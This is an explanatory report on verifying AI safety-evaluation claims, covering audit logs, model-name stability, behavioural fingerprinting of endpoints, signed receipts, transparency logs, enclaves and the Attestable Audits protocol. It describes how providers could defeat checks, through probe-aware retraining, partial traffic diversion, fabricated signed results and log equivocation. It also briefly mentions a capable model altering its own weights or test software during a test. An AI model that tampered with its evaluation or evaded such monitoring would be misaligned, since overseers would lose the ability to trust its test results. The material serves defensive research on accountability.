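The table applies only if somebody can hash the files on the provider's server. Users can't, because they see only the model's answers. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes having the server do this automatically. When training or fine-tuning ends, the developer's software hashes the finished weights with SHA-256 and signs the hash using Sigstore, a public signing service for software. Before loading the model, the server checks that the hash matches, that the signature is valid and appears in a transparency log, and that the accompanying metadata meet the company's policy, for example on safety configuration. If any check fails, the server does not load the model.

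This check would stop an engineer from deploying the wrong file by mistake. It offers much less protection against the provider, which runs the server and could remove the check without any outsider noticing.

Providers also have good reasons to change their systems after a test, so a check that blocks every change would not stay in use for long. An alternative is to record the changes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log that covers a model's life from training through evaluation and approval to deployment. Software adds an entry whenever it runs an evaluation, deploys a model or changes the model's settings, and staff add entries for decisions, such as who approved a release and on what conditions. Prompts, sampling settings and guardrails each have version numbers.

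The log is a hash chain. If eₖ is the k-th entry, its hash is

hₖ = H(eₖ ‖ hₖ₋₁)

so each hash depends on every earlier entry. Anyone who changes or deletes an old entry also changes all the hashes after it, and an auditor can find the break by recomputing the chain. For the model above, the log would list the evaluation with the hash of the original weights, the approval, and then the three changes with their dates and the people who authorised them. An auditor could see that the filter went off after the approval.

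Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank has to find out which model version and prompt the chatbot was using, and this information is often scattered across configuration files and email threads. A log that recorded the version and prompt would help the bank, and it would also help the yearly auditors in Illinois.

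Whoever keeps a hash-chained log can rewrite it from the beginning and recompute every hash in a few seconds, and the new chain will look valid. Others can detect the rewrite only if someone else holds one of the later hashes from the original chain. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest registering hashes with an outside timestamping or transparency service and having each writer sign its own entries. A developer that doesn't want to share its log can publish signed references to particular entries, together with the hashes of the relevant files, so that outsiders can later check that the entries and files haven't changed.

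The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If an engineer edits the system prompt through a tool that isn't connected to the log, an auditor will find an unbroken chain and no trace of the edit.

Guan applies a similar idea to individual requests. A trusted intermediary that rewrites a request, for instance to add a policy instruction, signs a receipt linking the hash of the old version to the hash of the new one. The user can then see that a declared change took place and who made it. According to Guan, none of this proves which weights produced the answer or whether there was a hidden prompt.

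### What a model name refers to

Outsiders without access to such a log can identify the model only by its name. Ristea and Mavroudis formally describe the conditions a name must meet before anyone can rely on a safety claim that uses it.

They define a *resolution* r as a mapping from identifiers to configurations, or to ⊥ if an identifier leads nowhere. An identifier i is *referentially stable* over a context C if every observation within C leads to the same configuration. The context can be a period of time, a country, a group of users or a combination of these. A safety claim about i is *bound* in C if i is stable there and doesn't lead to ⊥, and *unbound* otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system that the evaluator tested, but nobody in C can reliably trace the identifier back to that system.

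Git, the most widely used system for storing versions of software, has both kinds of identifier. It names each saved version by a hash of its contents, so that name always refers to the same contents. A branch name such as "main" moves forward by design with each new version, so a claim that "main" has no security holes may be bound to the branch's contents one afternoon but no longer bound to them the next morning. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a hosted model's name behaves more like a branch name, although regulators and researchers treat it like a hash.

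Investigators faced this problem after reports in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of American state attorneys general demanded corrections. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed as a fix.

The OpenAI fingerprints in the study mentioned earlier come from system_fingerprint, a field in the company's older API that OpenAI says identifies the backend configuration that served the request. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same prompt to six model names in batches of 100 requests. They kept the account, internet address, temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and random seed fixed, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

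Each model name received 11,600 requests. Requests to gpt-4.1 returned 223 distinct fingerprints, the most common of which appeared in only 7.2% of responses. The most consistent name was gpt-4o-2024-05-13, whose date should mean it refers to a frozen snapshot. It still returned 37 fingerprints, the most common appearing in 18.8% of responses. A user who recorded a fingerprint during an evaluation could therefore expect to see a different one on most later requests, even if OpenAI had changed nothing important.

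The fingerprints do carry some information about which model is running. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to that snapshot. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer API.

A changed fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean that the weights changed. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the field depends on, and a company serving millions of people from many data centres will run different hardware and software versions at once. The study counted fingerprints and did not measure whether the answers differed. A detected change can have an innocent explanation. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) monitored the answers of hosted models, and in December 2025 its system reported a change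 at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a name unstable when it leads to more than one "materially different" configuration, but they don't say how to decide which differences are material. Deleting a safety instruction probably affects whether a model helps with a bioweapon, while switching to a new graphics chip probably doesn't. The fingerprints can't distinguish between these changes, so the study shows that OpenAI's label doesn't reliably identify one configuration, but not how often the models themselves changed.

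### Recognising a model by its answers

Ristea and Mavroudis discuss two remedies, attested inference and behavioural fingerprinting. In attested inference, secure hardware signs each answer together with a report of the configuration that produced it. This requires the provider's cooperation. Anyone with API access can carry out behavioural fingerprinting. An auditor sends the model a fixed set of prompts and stores its answers, then later repeats the prompts and uses a statistical test to judge whether the answers still come from the same distribution.

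Leshin and colleagues use 800 requests per fingerprint, each only a few tokens (words or parts of words) long. Their software tests whether two fingerprints differ by more than chance. It measures the distance between the two sets of answers, then pools the answers, splits them at random many times and counts how often the random sets are at least as far apart as the original ones. If that almost never happens, the endpoint (the address where users reach the model) has probably changed.

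In tests on self-hosted models, with one change made at a time, the system detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and quantization from 16 to 8 bits at the next fingerprint. Detecting a temperature reduction from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints. When commercial providers of Kimi K2 were monitored in November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, was completely stable, while DeepInfra's changed at almost every measurement.

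Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to notice changes. A model gives every possible next token a score, and at temperature τ the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂ is

p₁ / p₂ = exp((z₁ − z₂) / τ)

If the two scores are exactly tied, each token is equally likely at any temperature. If a slight change to the weights then raises one score by 0.01, the ratio of their probabilities at a temperature of 1 becomes about 1.01, which an auditor would need a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the lower-scoring token almost never appears. Chauvin and colleagues therefore look for prompts on which a model alternates between two answers at the lowest temperature, and check whether it still does so later.

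Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days, using at most five such prompts per endpoint, and found lasting changes at eight. The provider Together AI confirmed one in its public changelog. On 29 January it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion, so customers who kept using the old name got a new model. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The study covered only cheap endpoints, so the results provide little evidence about how often the most advanced models change.

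Resellers seem to be a larger problem than ordinary updates. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints from unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. Eleven failed fingerprint verification, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. These services are third parties with an obvious reason to substitute cheaper models, so their record is weak evidence about the companies that publish system cards.

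An auditor also has to decide which changes a test should flag. Many providers add their own system prompt to a customer's request, which changes the wording of the answers but not the model's weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentProv* that, when such prompts were added, two tests based on wording wrongly flagged honest providers for substituting the model in 67% and 53% of cases. Their own test instead offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three that each create a calendar entry, and records which one it chooses over many attempts. Because this choice depends mostly on training, the false positive rate fell to 7%, and the test still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

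That is an advantage for a customer who wants to know whether she is getting the model she paid for. It may be a drawback for deployment match, because the system prompt is part of what the evaluator tested, and a test that ignores changes to the prompt could easily miss the deletion of a safety instruction. Chauvin and colleagues, by contrast, designed their method to react to any change, including harmless ones. An auditor could use both tests and, if only the sensitive one raised an alarm, ask the provider what it had changed.

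Both methods need a reference. For a model with public weights, the auditor can run her own copy. For a closed model, Wang and colleagues use the developer's official API, which works for checking a reseller but not the developer. To check whether a developer released the same model it tested, an outside evaluator would have to fingerprint the exact configuration under test during the pre-release evaluation, then compare that fingerprint with the public version. The issuer could include a hash of that fingerprint in the proof artifact, so that nobody could replace it later.

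### Why it fails against a provider that knows the probes

A behavioural fingerprint records only how a model answers the probes. A provider that knows the probes can train a new model to answer them as the old one did, or recognise them and send them to the old model. The auditor then receives the same distribution of answers as before, so no statistical test on them can detect the new model, however many times she repeats the probes.

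*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested how much this knowledge helps an attacker. Its method recognises unauthorised copies of a model by using prompts that make the model prefer one word over another. Attackers who knew the prompts and the word pairs could retrain a copy to prefer the other word, and escaped detection completely. When they knew only how the method worked in general, nearly all the copies remained detectable. These attackers were disguising a copy of a known model, whereas a provider hiding an update wants a new model to pass for the old one. Keeping the prompts secret probably helps in both cases, since the attacker has to know which answers to change.

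A provider can also make detection harder without knowing any probes. One tactic that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses is sending a randomly chosen share q of requests to a cheaper model. The distribution of answers then shifts only q times as far as it would under a complete swap, so the number of samples needed to detect the shift grows roughly as 1/q². If a provider diverted a tenth of its traffic, the auditor would need about a hundred times as many requests as for a complete swap.

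Auditors can respond by making their probes hard to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) sends each prompt only once and uses natural-looking questions, so its traffic looks like that of ordinary customers. It is also one of the two wording-based tests that Wang and colleagues found to be easily misled by system prompts. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend spreading requests over many accounts and locations and dividing the probes into a public set, which anyone can rerun, and a private set. If only the private probes show a change, the provider has probably tuned its model to the public set.

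The auditor has to change her private probes regularly, because the provider receives each one when she uses it. A new probe is useful only if she already has the original model's answer to it, so she would have to collect many answers before release and use them gradually. Other people can't repeat a check whose questions are secret, so they have to trust that she didn't pick probes to suit her conclusion. She could reduce that worry by publishing the Merkle root of all her private probes and the original answers at the start, then disclosing each probe once she has finished with it.

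## Who issues the artifact, and what the issuer saw

A signed record can identify the exact weights, test and result and still be false, because the issuer may never have seen the test run. Suppose a developer skips its bioweapons test, and an employee writes a results file reporting no dangerous answers to 500 questions. The employee hashes the file together with the real weights and questions, then looks for an issuer to sign the record. Whether anyone notices the fabrication depends on what the issuer saw.

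### Four issuers and an invented result

The simplest issuer is the developer itself, whose signature verifies on an invented file as well as on a genuine one.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the evaluation services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI don't sign their results, so readers depend on the developer to report the results honestly. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a common format for testing AI agents. Its current version produces unsigned reports that anyone who handles them could edit, but hashes and signatures are planned.

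Anthropic and Google already sign blocks of their models' reasoning so that their own systems can recognise the blocks when a customer sends them back, but outsiders can't use the signatures to confirm where a block came from. Ansari rates cryptographic proof of evaluation results as a research problem, which on the paper's scale means roughly five to ten years of work. An engineer could add a plain signature to a results file in an afternoon, so the rating makes sense only if it refers to records that also show how the results were produced.

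The second possible issuer is an outside server that receives a hash, adds the date and signs both. GLACIS's *Your model card says you ran safety evaluations. Can you prove it?* advertises such a service. The customer's computer hashes the prompts and answers and sends only the hash to an outside network, which the company compares to "notarizing a document without the notary reading it". In its sample code, the customer's own program supplies the model's answer, the model's name and the name of the test. The server would therefore sign the hash whether the file was genuine or invented, though it would add a date that the developer didn't choose.

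An outside server can also run the evaluation and sign the results. The design for grant applications described earlier, from *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, works this way. Software inside a secure enclave hashes the complete input, runs the model, hashes the output and signs both hashes with a key it created for that session. A developer cannot submit an invented results file, because the server writes the file. The developer could still cheat by supplying the weights of a safer model, but then the signed hash would not match the released weights.

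Many outside evaluators see less than such a server does, because they test a model through the developer's API. They see the questions and answers but not the weights. Such an evaluator can truthfully sign that a certain address returned these answers at a certain time. If it also signs a hash of the weights, it is repeating what the developer told it.

| Issuer | What it saw | Would it sign the invented file? |
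|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whatever the developer chose to look at | Yes |
| Outside notary | A hash | Yes, with a reliable date |
| Outside evaluator using an API | Questions and answers | No, but it can't tell which weights answered |
| Outside server that runs the test | Weights, questions and answers | No |

"Server-issued" adds nothing if the developer controls the server. A developer could rent a machine, create a key on it and call it an evaluation service, and its staff could then feed that machine any file they liked. The same is true if another company owns the machine but the developer's engineers can log in as administrators or have a copy of the key. A regulator should therefore ask who is able to make the server sign. (Hardware can restrict even the server's owner, by tying the key to one particular program.)

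### Four drafts of a receipt

In 2026 several people proposed formats for signed records of AI activity, which they mostly call receipts. They published the proposals as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops technical standards for the internet. The four drafts discussed here are individual proposals, not adopted standards. Each expires after six months unless its author renews it, and each includes a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". The drafts cover single answers or decisions by an AI system, and none was written for safety evaluations. But an evaluation consists of many such answers, and a receipt for an evaluation would need most of the same fields.

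*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) defines the smallest format. It has twelve required fields and records whether a gateway allowed or blocked a request to a model. One field is an estimate, in euros, of the cost that the gateway prevented. The signature covers this estimate just as it covers the hash of the request, but Chueayen keeps the field for compatibility with older software and tells verifiers not to treat it as proof of savings.

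*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a longer receipt for models running in secure enclaves and classifies its fields by how a reader could confirm them. A reader has only the signer's word for eleven of the sixteen required fields, including the model's name, its version and the time. Three others are hashes that a reader can compare with files or reference values they already have. The remaining two become meaningful only after someone has checked the hardware's signed report.

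*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) borrows from the system that email providers use to detect forged senders. An AI provider signs each answer its model gives, and a public register lists the provider's keys. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) is for companies that must keep records under laws such as the EU AI Act. The draft requires the issuer to be a legal entity, so that a court has someone to summon.

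An evaluation receipt that combined their features might look like this:

| Field | Contents | What a regulator compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and key label | Who signed, and with which key | A list of keys she already trusts |
| File hashes | Weights, configuration, test code, test data, result | The files themselves |
| Nonce | A random number used only once | The number she sent |
| Signing time | The time on the issuer's clock | The date in an outside log |
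| Expiry | When the receipt stops supporting a decision | Today's date |
| Signature | Covers all the fields above | The issuer's public key |
| Log proof | Hashes leading to the log's signed root | The root she calculates |

### What a verifier checks

A regulator who receives such a receipt would make six checks.

1. *Signature.* She takes the issuer's public key from a source she already trusts and verifies the signature over all the fields. Chueayen's receipts contain a public key, but a forger could simply include his own, so the verifier has to compare it with one she obtained elsewhere. Flores likewise forbids a verifier to let the seal decide which entry in the register she consults.
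2. *Key validity.* She looks up whether the key was in use on the signing date and whether the issuer has reported it stolen.
3. *Hashes.* She hashes the files she has and compares them with the receipt.
4. *Nonce.* She confirms that the receipt contains the random number she sent when she asked for the test. Suppose users report that a model has begun to help with pathogens, and she asks the developer to test it again. The developer could replay February's receipt, whose signature, key and hashes are all in order, and only the missing nonce would give it away. Flores requires at least 128 random bits and a new number for every request. The verifier has to choose the number, since a signer who chose it could prepare receipts in advance.
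5. *Expiry.* She confirms that the receipt is recent enough for the decision she has to make. Flores recommends rejecting a seal dated more than 300 seconds before the answer arrived, which suits a chatbot but not an evaluation that officials may read a year later. Gomes Marques tells verifiers not to reject a receipt merely because it is old. An evaluation receipt could reasonably expire as grounds for a release while remaining valid as a record of the test.
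6. *Log inclusion.* She combines the receipt's hash with the hashes in the log proof and confirms that she arrives at the root that the log's operator signed.

If the developer is the issuer, a receipt for the file of invented results passes all six checks. The employee only has to copy the regulator's nonce into the record before signing it. A notary's signature on the same record would also pass the checks.

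Flores acknowledges that a provider that signs a false model name still produces a valid seal, and that the draft cannot detect the lie. According to Flores, the signature only changes what happens afterwards, because the author of an unsigned claim can deny having made it, while a signed claim is "a durable, attributable artifact held by the party who was deceived". Chueayen adds that a valid receipt doesn't establish when it was created, whether the named model ran, whether the issuer left out other decisions or whether the decision was right.

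Preventing an issuer from denying its claims matters less for a system card than for a chatbot's answer, because a company can hardly deny writing a card it published on its own website. Signing a hash of the weights helps with evaluations because it identifies exactly which model the claim covers. If an employee later reveals that nobody ran the test, the developer can't reply that the card referred to a different snapshot.

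### Logs, and logs with two histories

A transparency log is a public list of records that only grows. Unlike the drafts, the main design for such logs has passed IETF review and is now a Proposed Standard. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, compares the operator of a log to a notary. The operator checks the issuer's signature, applies a published policy about whose records it accepts, adds the record and returns a signed proof of inclusion. It doesn't have to understand the record, which the issuer may encrypt or replace with a hash. The dishonest developer could therefore still log the invented results file. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable".

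The proof of inclusion uses the same kind of Merkle tree as the test questions in the previous section. Suppose a log has four records whose toy hashes are again 12, 50, 30 and 81, so its root is 35. Four more records arrive with a combined hash of 60. The new root is 17, the remainder when 3 × 35 + 5 × 60 = 405 is divided by 97. A regulator who kept the old root can repeat this calculation and see that the longer log still contains the first four records unchanged.

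A dishonest operator can get around this by keeping two versions of the log, which engineers call equivocation. Suppose the third record is an embarrassing test result. The operator shows the regulator the true log but gives journalists one that replaces that result with a milder record, whose hash is 44. In the journalists' version, the hashes of the last two records combine to 52 and the root becomes 51. Each group's proofs verify against the root it was given, so neither notices anything wrong until they compare roots. Two different signed roots, 35 and 51, for a log of four records would then prove that the operator had lied.

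Birkholz and colleagues write that any auditor with read access can easily pinpoint an inconsistency. But an auditor who has seen only one version has nothing to compare it with, so someone has to collect roots from different places. Independent witnesses can do this by countersigning each root, and the standard also allows an issuer to register the same record in several logs.

A log also can't reveal a test that nobody submitted to it.

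### Stolen keys

A thief who copies an issuer's private key can sign anything and put any date on it. Flores therefore distinguishes between a *retired* key, which the issuer has stopped using for routine reasons, and a *compromised* one. Signatures made before a key's retirement remain valid. If the key is compromised, the verifier has to reject every signature made with it, because a forgery with last year's date looks exactly like a genuine signature from last year.

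Under this rule, a developer that regrets a signed claim can falsely announce that someone stole its key, which invalidates the claim along with everything else the key signed. Flores concedes that an outsider can't tell a real theft from a false report of one, and advises verifiers to keep their original verdict together with the version of the register they based it on.

An outside log would help more. If the log registered a receipt in February and the thief got the key in June, the thief cannot have forged the receipt. The developer would have to claim that the theft happened before February and went unnoticed for months, which a court might find hard to believe.

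The register of keys is another target, since whoever controls it could list a false key under a developer's name. In Flores's design, the provider also publishes a hash of its keys under its own internet domain, so a forger would need to control both the register and the domain.

### Dating a test

Gomes Marques forbids issuers to backdate their receipts, but verifiers couldn't enforce this from the receipt alone because the issuer writes the date. The draft therefore also requires a timestamp from an outside authority, which receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. The timestamp proves that the record existed by that time, but the record may be older. For example, a developer can submit a hash in March for a file it wrote in January.

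To prove that it was made *after* some date, a record has to contain something that nobody could have known before then. Public randomness beacons publish a new random number at regular intervals for this purpose. A record that contains the number from noon on 3 March cannot have existed before then. The regulator's nonce also proves freshness, but, as Tsyrulnikov points out, only to the party that issued it. A journalist can't know when the regulator chose the nonce, whereas anyone can look up when a beacon published its number.

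The hash of the final weights is also unpredictable, since nobody can compute it before training ends. A record that contains this hash must have been made after training ended, although outsiders don't know when that was.

Copying a beacon's number into a record dates the record and not the test. The developer could have run the test in February and written it up in March. For the answers to be later than 3 March, the number has to influence them. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, starting from a number called a seed, so the evaluator can calculate the seed from the beacon's number b and the hash of the weights:

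seed = H(b ‖ H(W))

Answers from an earlier run would have used a different seed. Someone with access to the weights could check this by repeating part of the test, though only approximately, because the same model on the same kind of chip doesn't always give identical output.

A developer and an outside evaluator could then bracket a test between the final weights and the release:

| Date | Step | What it proves |
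|---|---|---|
| 2 March | An outside log registers H(W) | The weights existed by 2 March |
| 3 March, noon | The beacon publishes b, and the evaluator starts the test with the new seed | The answers are later than noon on 3 March |
| 10 March | The log registers the signed record, with the result | The test was over by 10 March |
| 14 March | The developer releases the model | Anyone can see the date |

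The log cannot show on 2 March that the weights are final, which can be confirmed only if the released weights have the same hash. When the developer is the issuer, the dates also don't prove that the test was run, because an employee could invent the answers on 5 March and add the correct random number. If an outside server ran the test, however, the table establishes the timing, for which readers of a system card have to trust the developer.

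### Blocking deployment until the signatures arrive

A regulator who makes all these checks after the release may find a problem too late. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring signed evidence before an AI agent can take a consequential, irreversible action, such as deploying software or prescribing medicine. Salfeld-Nebgen has also built a small working version.

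In the software example, an agent can't put a new program into service itself. It sends a request to a gatekeeper program, which replies with a random identifier and a list of required evidence. The agent then goes to three separate services: one that ran the software's automatic tests, one that keeps the records of human code review and one that scanned for security flaws. Each service uses its own key to sign its finding together with the identifier and an expiry time. The identifier works as a nonce, so the agent can't reuse evidence from an earlier request.

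The gatekeeper checks each signature, identifier and expiry time and confirms that nothing is missing. It then applies a fixed rule, which here requires that all tests passed and cover at least 80% of the code, that two people approved the code with no comments left unresolved, and that the scan found no serious vulnerabilities. If any condition fails, the gatekeeper blocks the deployment. It records every decision in a log that others can check.

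The same arrangement could govern the release of a model. The gatekeeper might require a receipt from an outside evaluation server for the hash of the weights, proof that a log registered it, and a signed approval from the company's safety committee. A missing document would stop the release. xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, and critics could only object afterwards.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the gatekeeper verifies who signed a finding, not whether the finding is true, so a dishonest service or a leaked key defeats the condition it covers. Facts can also change between the check and the action. A short expiry time shortens this gap but doesn't eliminate it, so an engineer could still load different weights a minute after the gatekeeper approved the right ones.

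A developer that runs both the gatekeeper and the servers can also bypass the procedure. The gatekeeper would constrain a developer only if someone else ran it, such as the cloud company that hosts the model. A developer like Google, which serves its models from its own data centres, has no such host.

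## Running the evaluation inside secure hardware

If an outside server loads the weights, runs the test and signs the results, no employee can fake a record just by writing a results file. But the developer has to put its weights on someone else's machine, and the evaluator has to put secret test questions on a machine that also runs the developer's software. A secure enclave is meant to make this acceptable to both. The hardware encrypts everything in the enclave so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It also signs a report of the software inside, so each side can check that software before sending anything.

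### How an enclave starts

Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX had little memory and could run only purpose-built programs. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that developers can now run ordinary software in an enclave without rewriting it. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use such machines to process customers' AI requests privately.

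On an ordinary server, the hypervisor (the program that creates and runs virtual machines) can read the virtual machines' memory. When an enclave starts, the processor creates a key and uses it to encrypt whatever the enclave writes to memory. The hypervisor can still move this data but can read only ciphertext. The key stays in hardware that no software can read, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops.

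As described earlier, each layer of software hashes the next one during startup, and the chip signs the hashes with its permanent private key. The processor collects them in a register that software can add to but can't overwrite. If m is the register's current value and ℓ is the next layer, the new value is

m′ = H(m ‖ H(ℓ))

The toy rule from the Merkle tree, which takes the remainder when 3L + 5R is divided by 97, works here too, with L as the register's current value and R as the next hash. Suppose the register starts at 0, and the firmware, operating system and evaluation program have the hashes 12, 50 and 30. The register then goes to 60, 42 and 82. If the cloud operator installs an altered operating system with the hash 70, the register goes to 60, 45 and 91. The altered system can't conceal the change, because the firmware recorded the system's hash before running it.

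The chip signs the final value together with the verifier's random number and a public key that the enclave has just created. Without this key, a dishonest operator could show the verifier a genuine report from one machine and then send her files to another. If she encrypts her files with the public key in the report, only the enclave that produced the report can read them.

A large language model also needs a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory outside the main processor's control. NVIDIA's H100 GPU signs its own report with its own key. The two processors encrypt the connection between them, and the enclave can attach the GPU's report to its own.

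### Linking the hash to source code

A final value of 82 is useless to a regulator unless she knows which software produces it. She can find out by compiling the public source code and hashing the result, but compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files. A reproducible build keeps every tool and input the same, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. The regulator can compile it herself or rely on someone else to do it. Trask and colleagues point out that all honest rebuilders get the same hash, so one person publishing a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

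She can then check the report's signature, random number and hashes. The developer and the evaluator each do the same and send their files only if everything matches. Loading the weights before these checks would expose them to software that nobody had confirmed.

Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's own firmware, because chip makers keep that code secret. Trask and colleagues argue that this requires little extra trust, since users already rely on the chip maker to certify the key that signs the report. Every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't alter it for one victim. The report also includes the firmware's security version, so a verifier can reject any version with known flaws.

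A correct hash is reassuring only if the software it identifies is secure. If the operating system allowed remote login, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the report. Enclave systems therefore leave out remote login, keyboards and screens, and restrict what programs can send out.

### What the measurement misses

Gloria Z considers incomplete measurement perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. Trail of Bits, an outside security firm, found weaknesses of this kind when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service. Programs often take instructions from settings outside the program file, so secure hardware doesn't automatically close the gap described earlier, where records covered a filter's program but not its serving settings.

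The register also records only what the machine loaded at startup. An attacker who later takes over the operating system can replace programs without changing the register. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, reduces this risk with a small startup program that enforces a measured configuration file and adds the outcome to the signed report.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with tests of very capable models. If a model tried to alter its own weights or the test software, they write, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This would require a separate program that keeps hashing the files during the test and stops the machine if they change, because a measurement taken at startup stays the same whatever the model does afterwards.

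### The Attestable Audits protocol

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a full protocol for running safety tests in enclaves. They assume that the developer won't share its weights, that the auditor will show the test only to a regulator, and that neither trusts the owner of the machine. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the audit code and data.

The protocol has three steps, each run in a fresh enclave that starts from a public software image. Each enclave creates a key pair and publishes an attestation of its image and public key. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, encrypt their files so that only that enclave can read them, and send them. The enclave shuts down when it finishes.

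1. *Preparation.* This step is optional and exists because a large model may not fit in the enclave that runs the test. The developer sends the full model M. The enclave quantizes it into a smaller model M_q, hashes both and returns M_q to the developer in encrypted form.
2. *Audit.* The developer sends M_q and the auditor sends AC and AD. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that prevents the model's code and the audit code from interfering with the program around them. The output is a single overall result, R.
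3. *Inference.* A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The developer loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash differs from the attested one. A user then sends an encrypted prompt p and gets back the answer x with a new attestation.

| Step | What the attestation binds together | What it allows a reader to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | H(M) and H(M_q) | The small model came from the large one |
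| Audit | H(M_q), H(AC + AD) and R | This model got this result on this test |
| Inference | H(M), p, x and R | The model with this result gave this answer |

The enclave publishes the first two attestations in a transparency log. The third goes to the user, who can show it to a regulator if the answer reveals a danger that the audit missed.

The paper's description of the audit step differs slightly from its pseudocode. In the text, the attestation covers the result, R, but in the pseudocode the enclave has the chip sign only the hashes of the model and the audit, and publishes R separately. Engineers should follow the text, because if the signature didn't cover R, someone could republish a genuine attestation with a better score.

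The inference step is the protocol's most useful contribution because it addresses deployment match, which the methods in the earlier sections could not establish against an uncooperative provider. Users can't hash the files on a provider's server, so the enclave hashes them and signs every answer. This would detect weights replaced after the audit, but it would detect a changed system prompt or a disabled filter only if the developer had built the prompt and filter into the measured image and the user compared that image with the one from the audit.

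If the developer serves the full model M, the user receives answers from M with a score that the quantized model M_q earned. The preparation attestation proves that M_q was derived from M, but not that the two behave alike. Quantizing usually changes a model only slightly, but a regulator would want evidence that this holds for the particular danger that concerns her.

### What the prototype cost

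Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, and stored each weight in 4 bits so that the model would fit. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (checks for toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

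| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues write that running the benchmarks on the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as on a GPU. That figure matches the ordinary four-core run, which cost $2.61 compared with $0.12 for the GPU. The enclave run cost $5.80, or about 48 times as much as the GPU.

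Most of the difference comes from the lack of a GPU, not the enclave. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower. It cost about twice as much because Amazon's design reserves part of the machine for the host, so the researchers had to rent a larger one. The three runs without a GPU got similar scores, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences to random sampling.

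A test of 500 prompts using 1,000 tokens each would cost about $29 in the enclave and about 60 cents on the GPU, so the difference in cost would hardly matter. But the enclave would need more than three days, compared with about 41 minutes on the GPU. That delay would be a serious problem for a developer with a release date, and the most advanced models are far too large to run in an enclave at all.

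Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version with secure GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they haven't built one. Trask and colleagues cite a much lower figure from NVIDIA, less than 5%, which they didn't measure themselves. That figure is plausible for computation on a single chip, but it doesn't cover preparing the software or connecting many chips.

### A trial with a public model

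A trial in 2024 had already used an enclave with a secure GPU, an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation that used secrets from both. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial as small-scale. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset.

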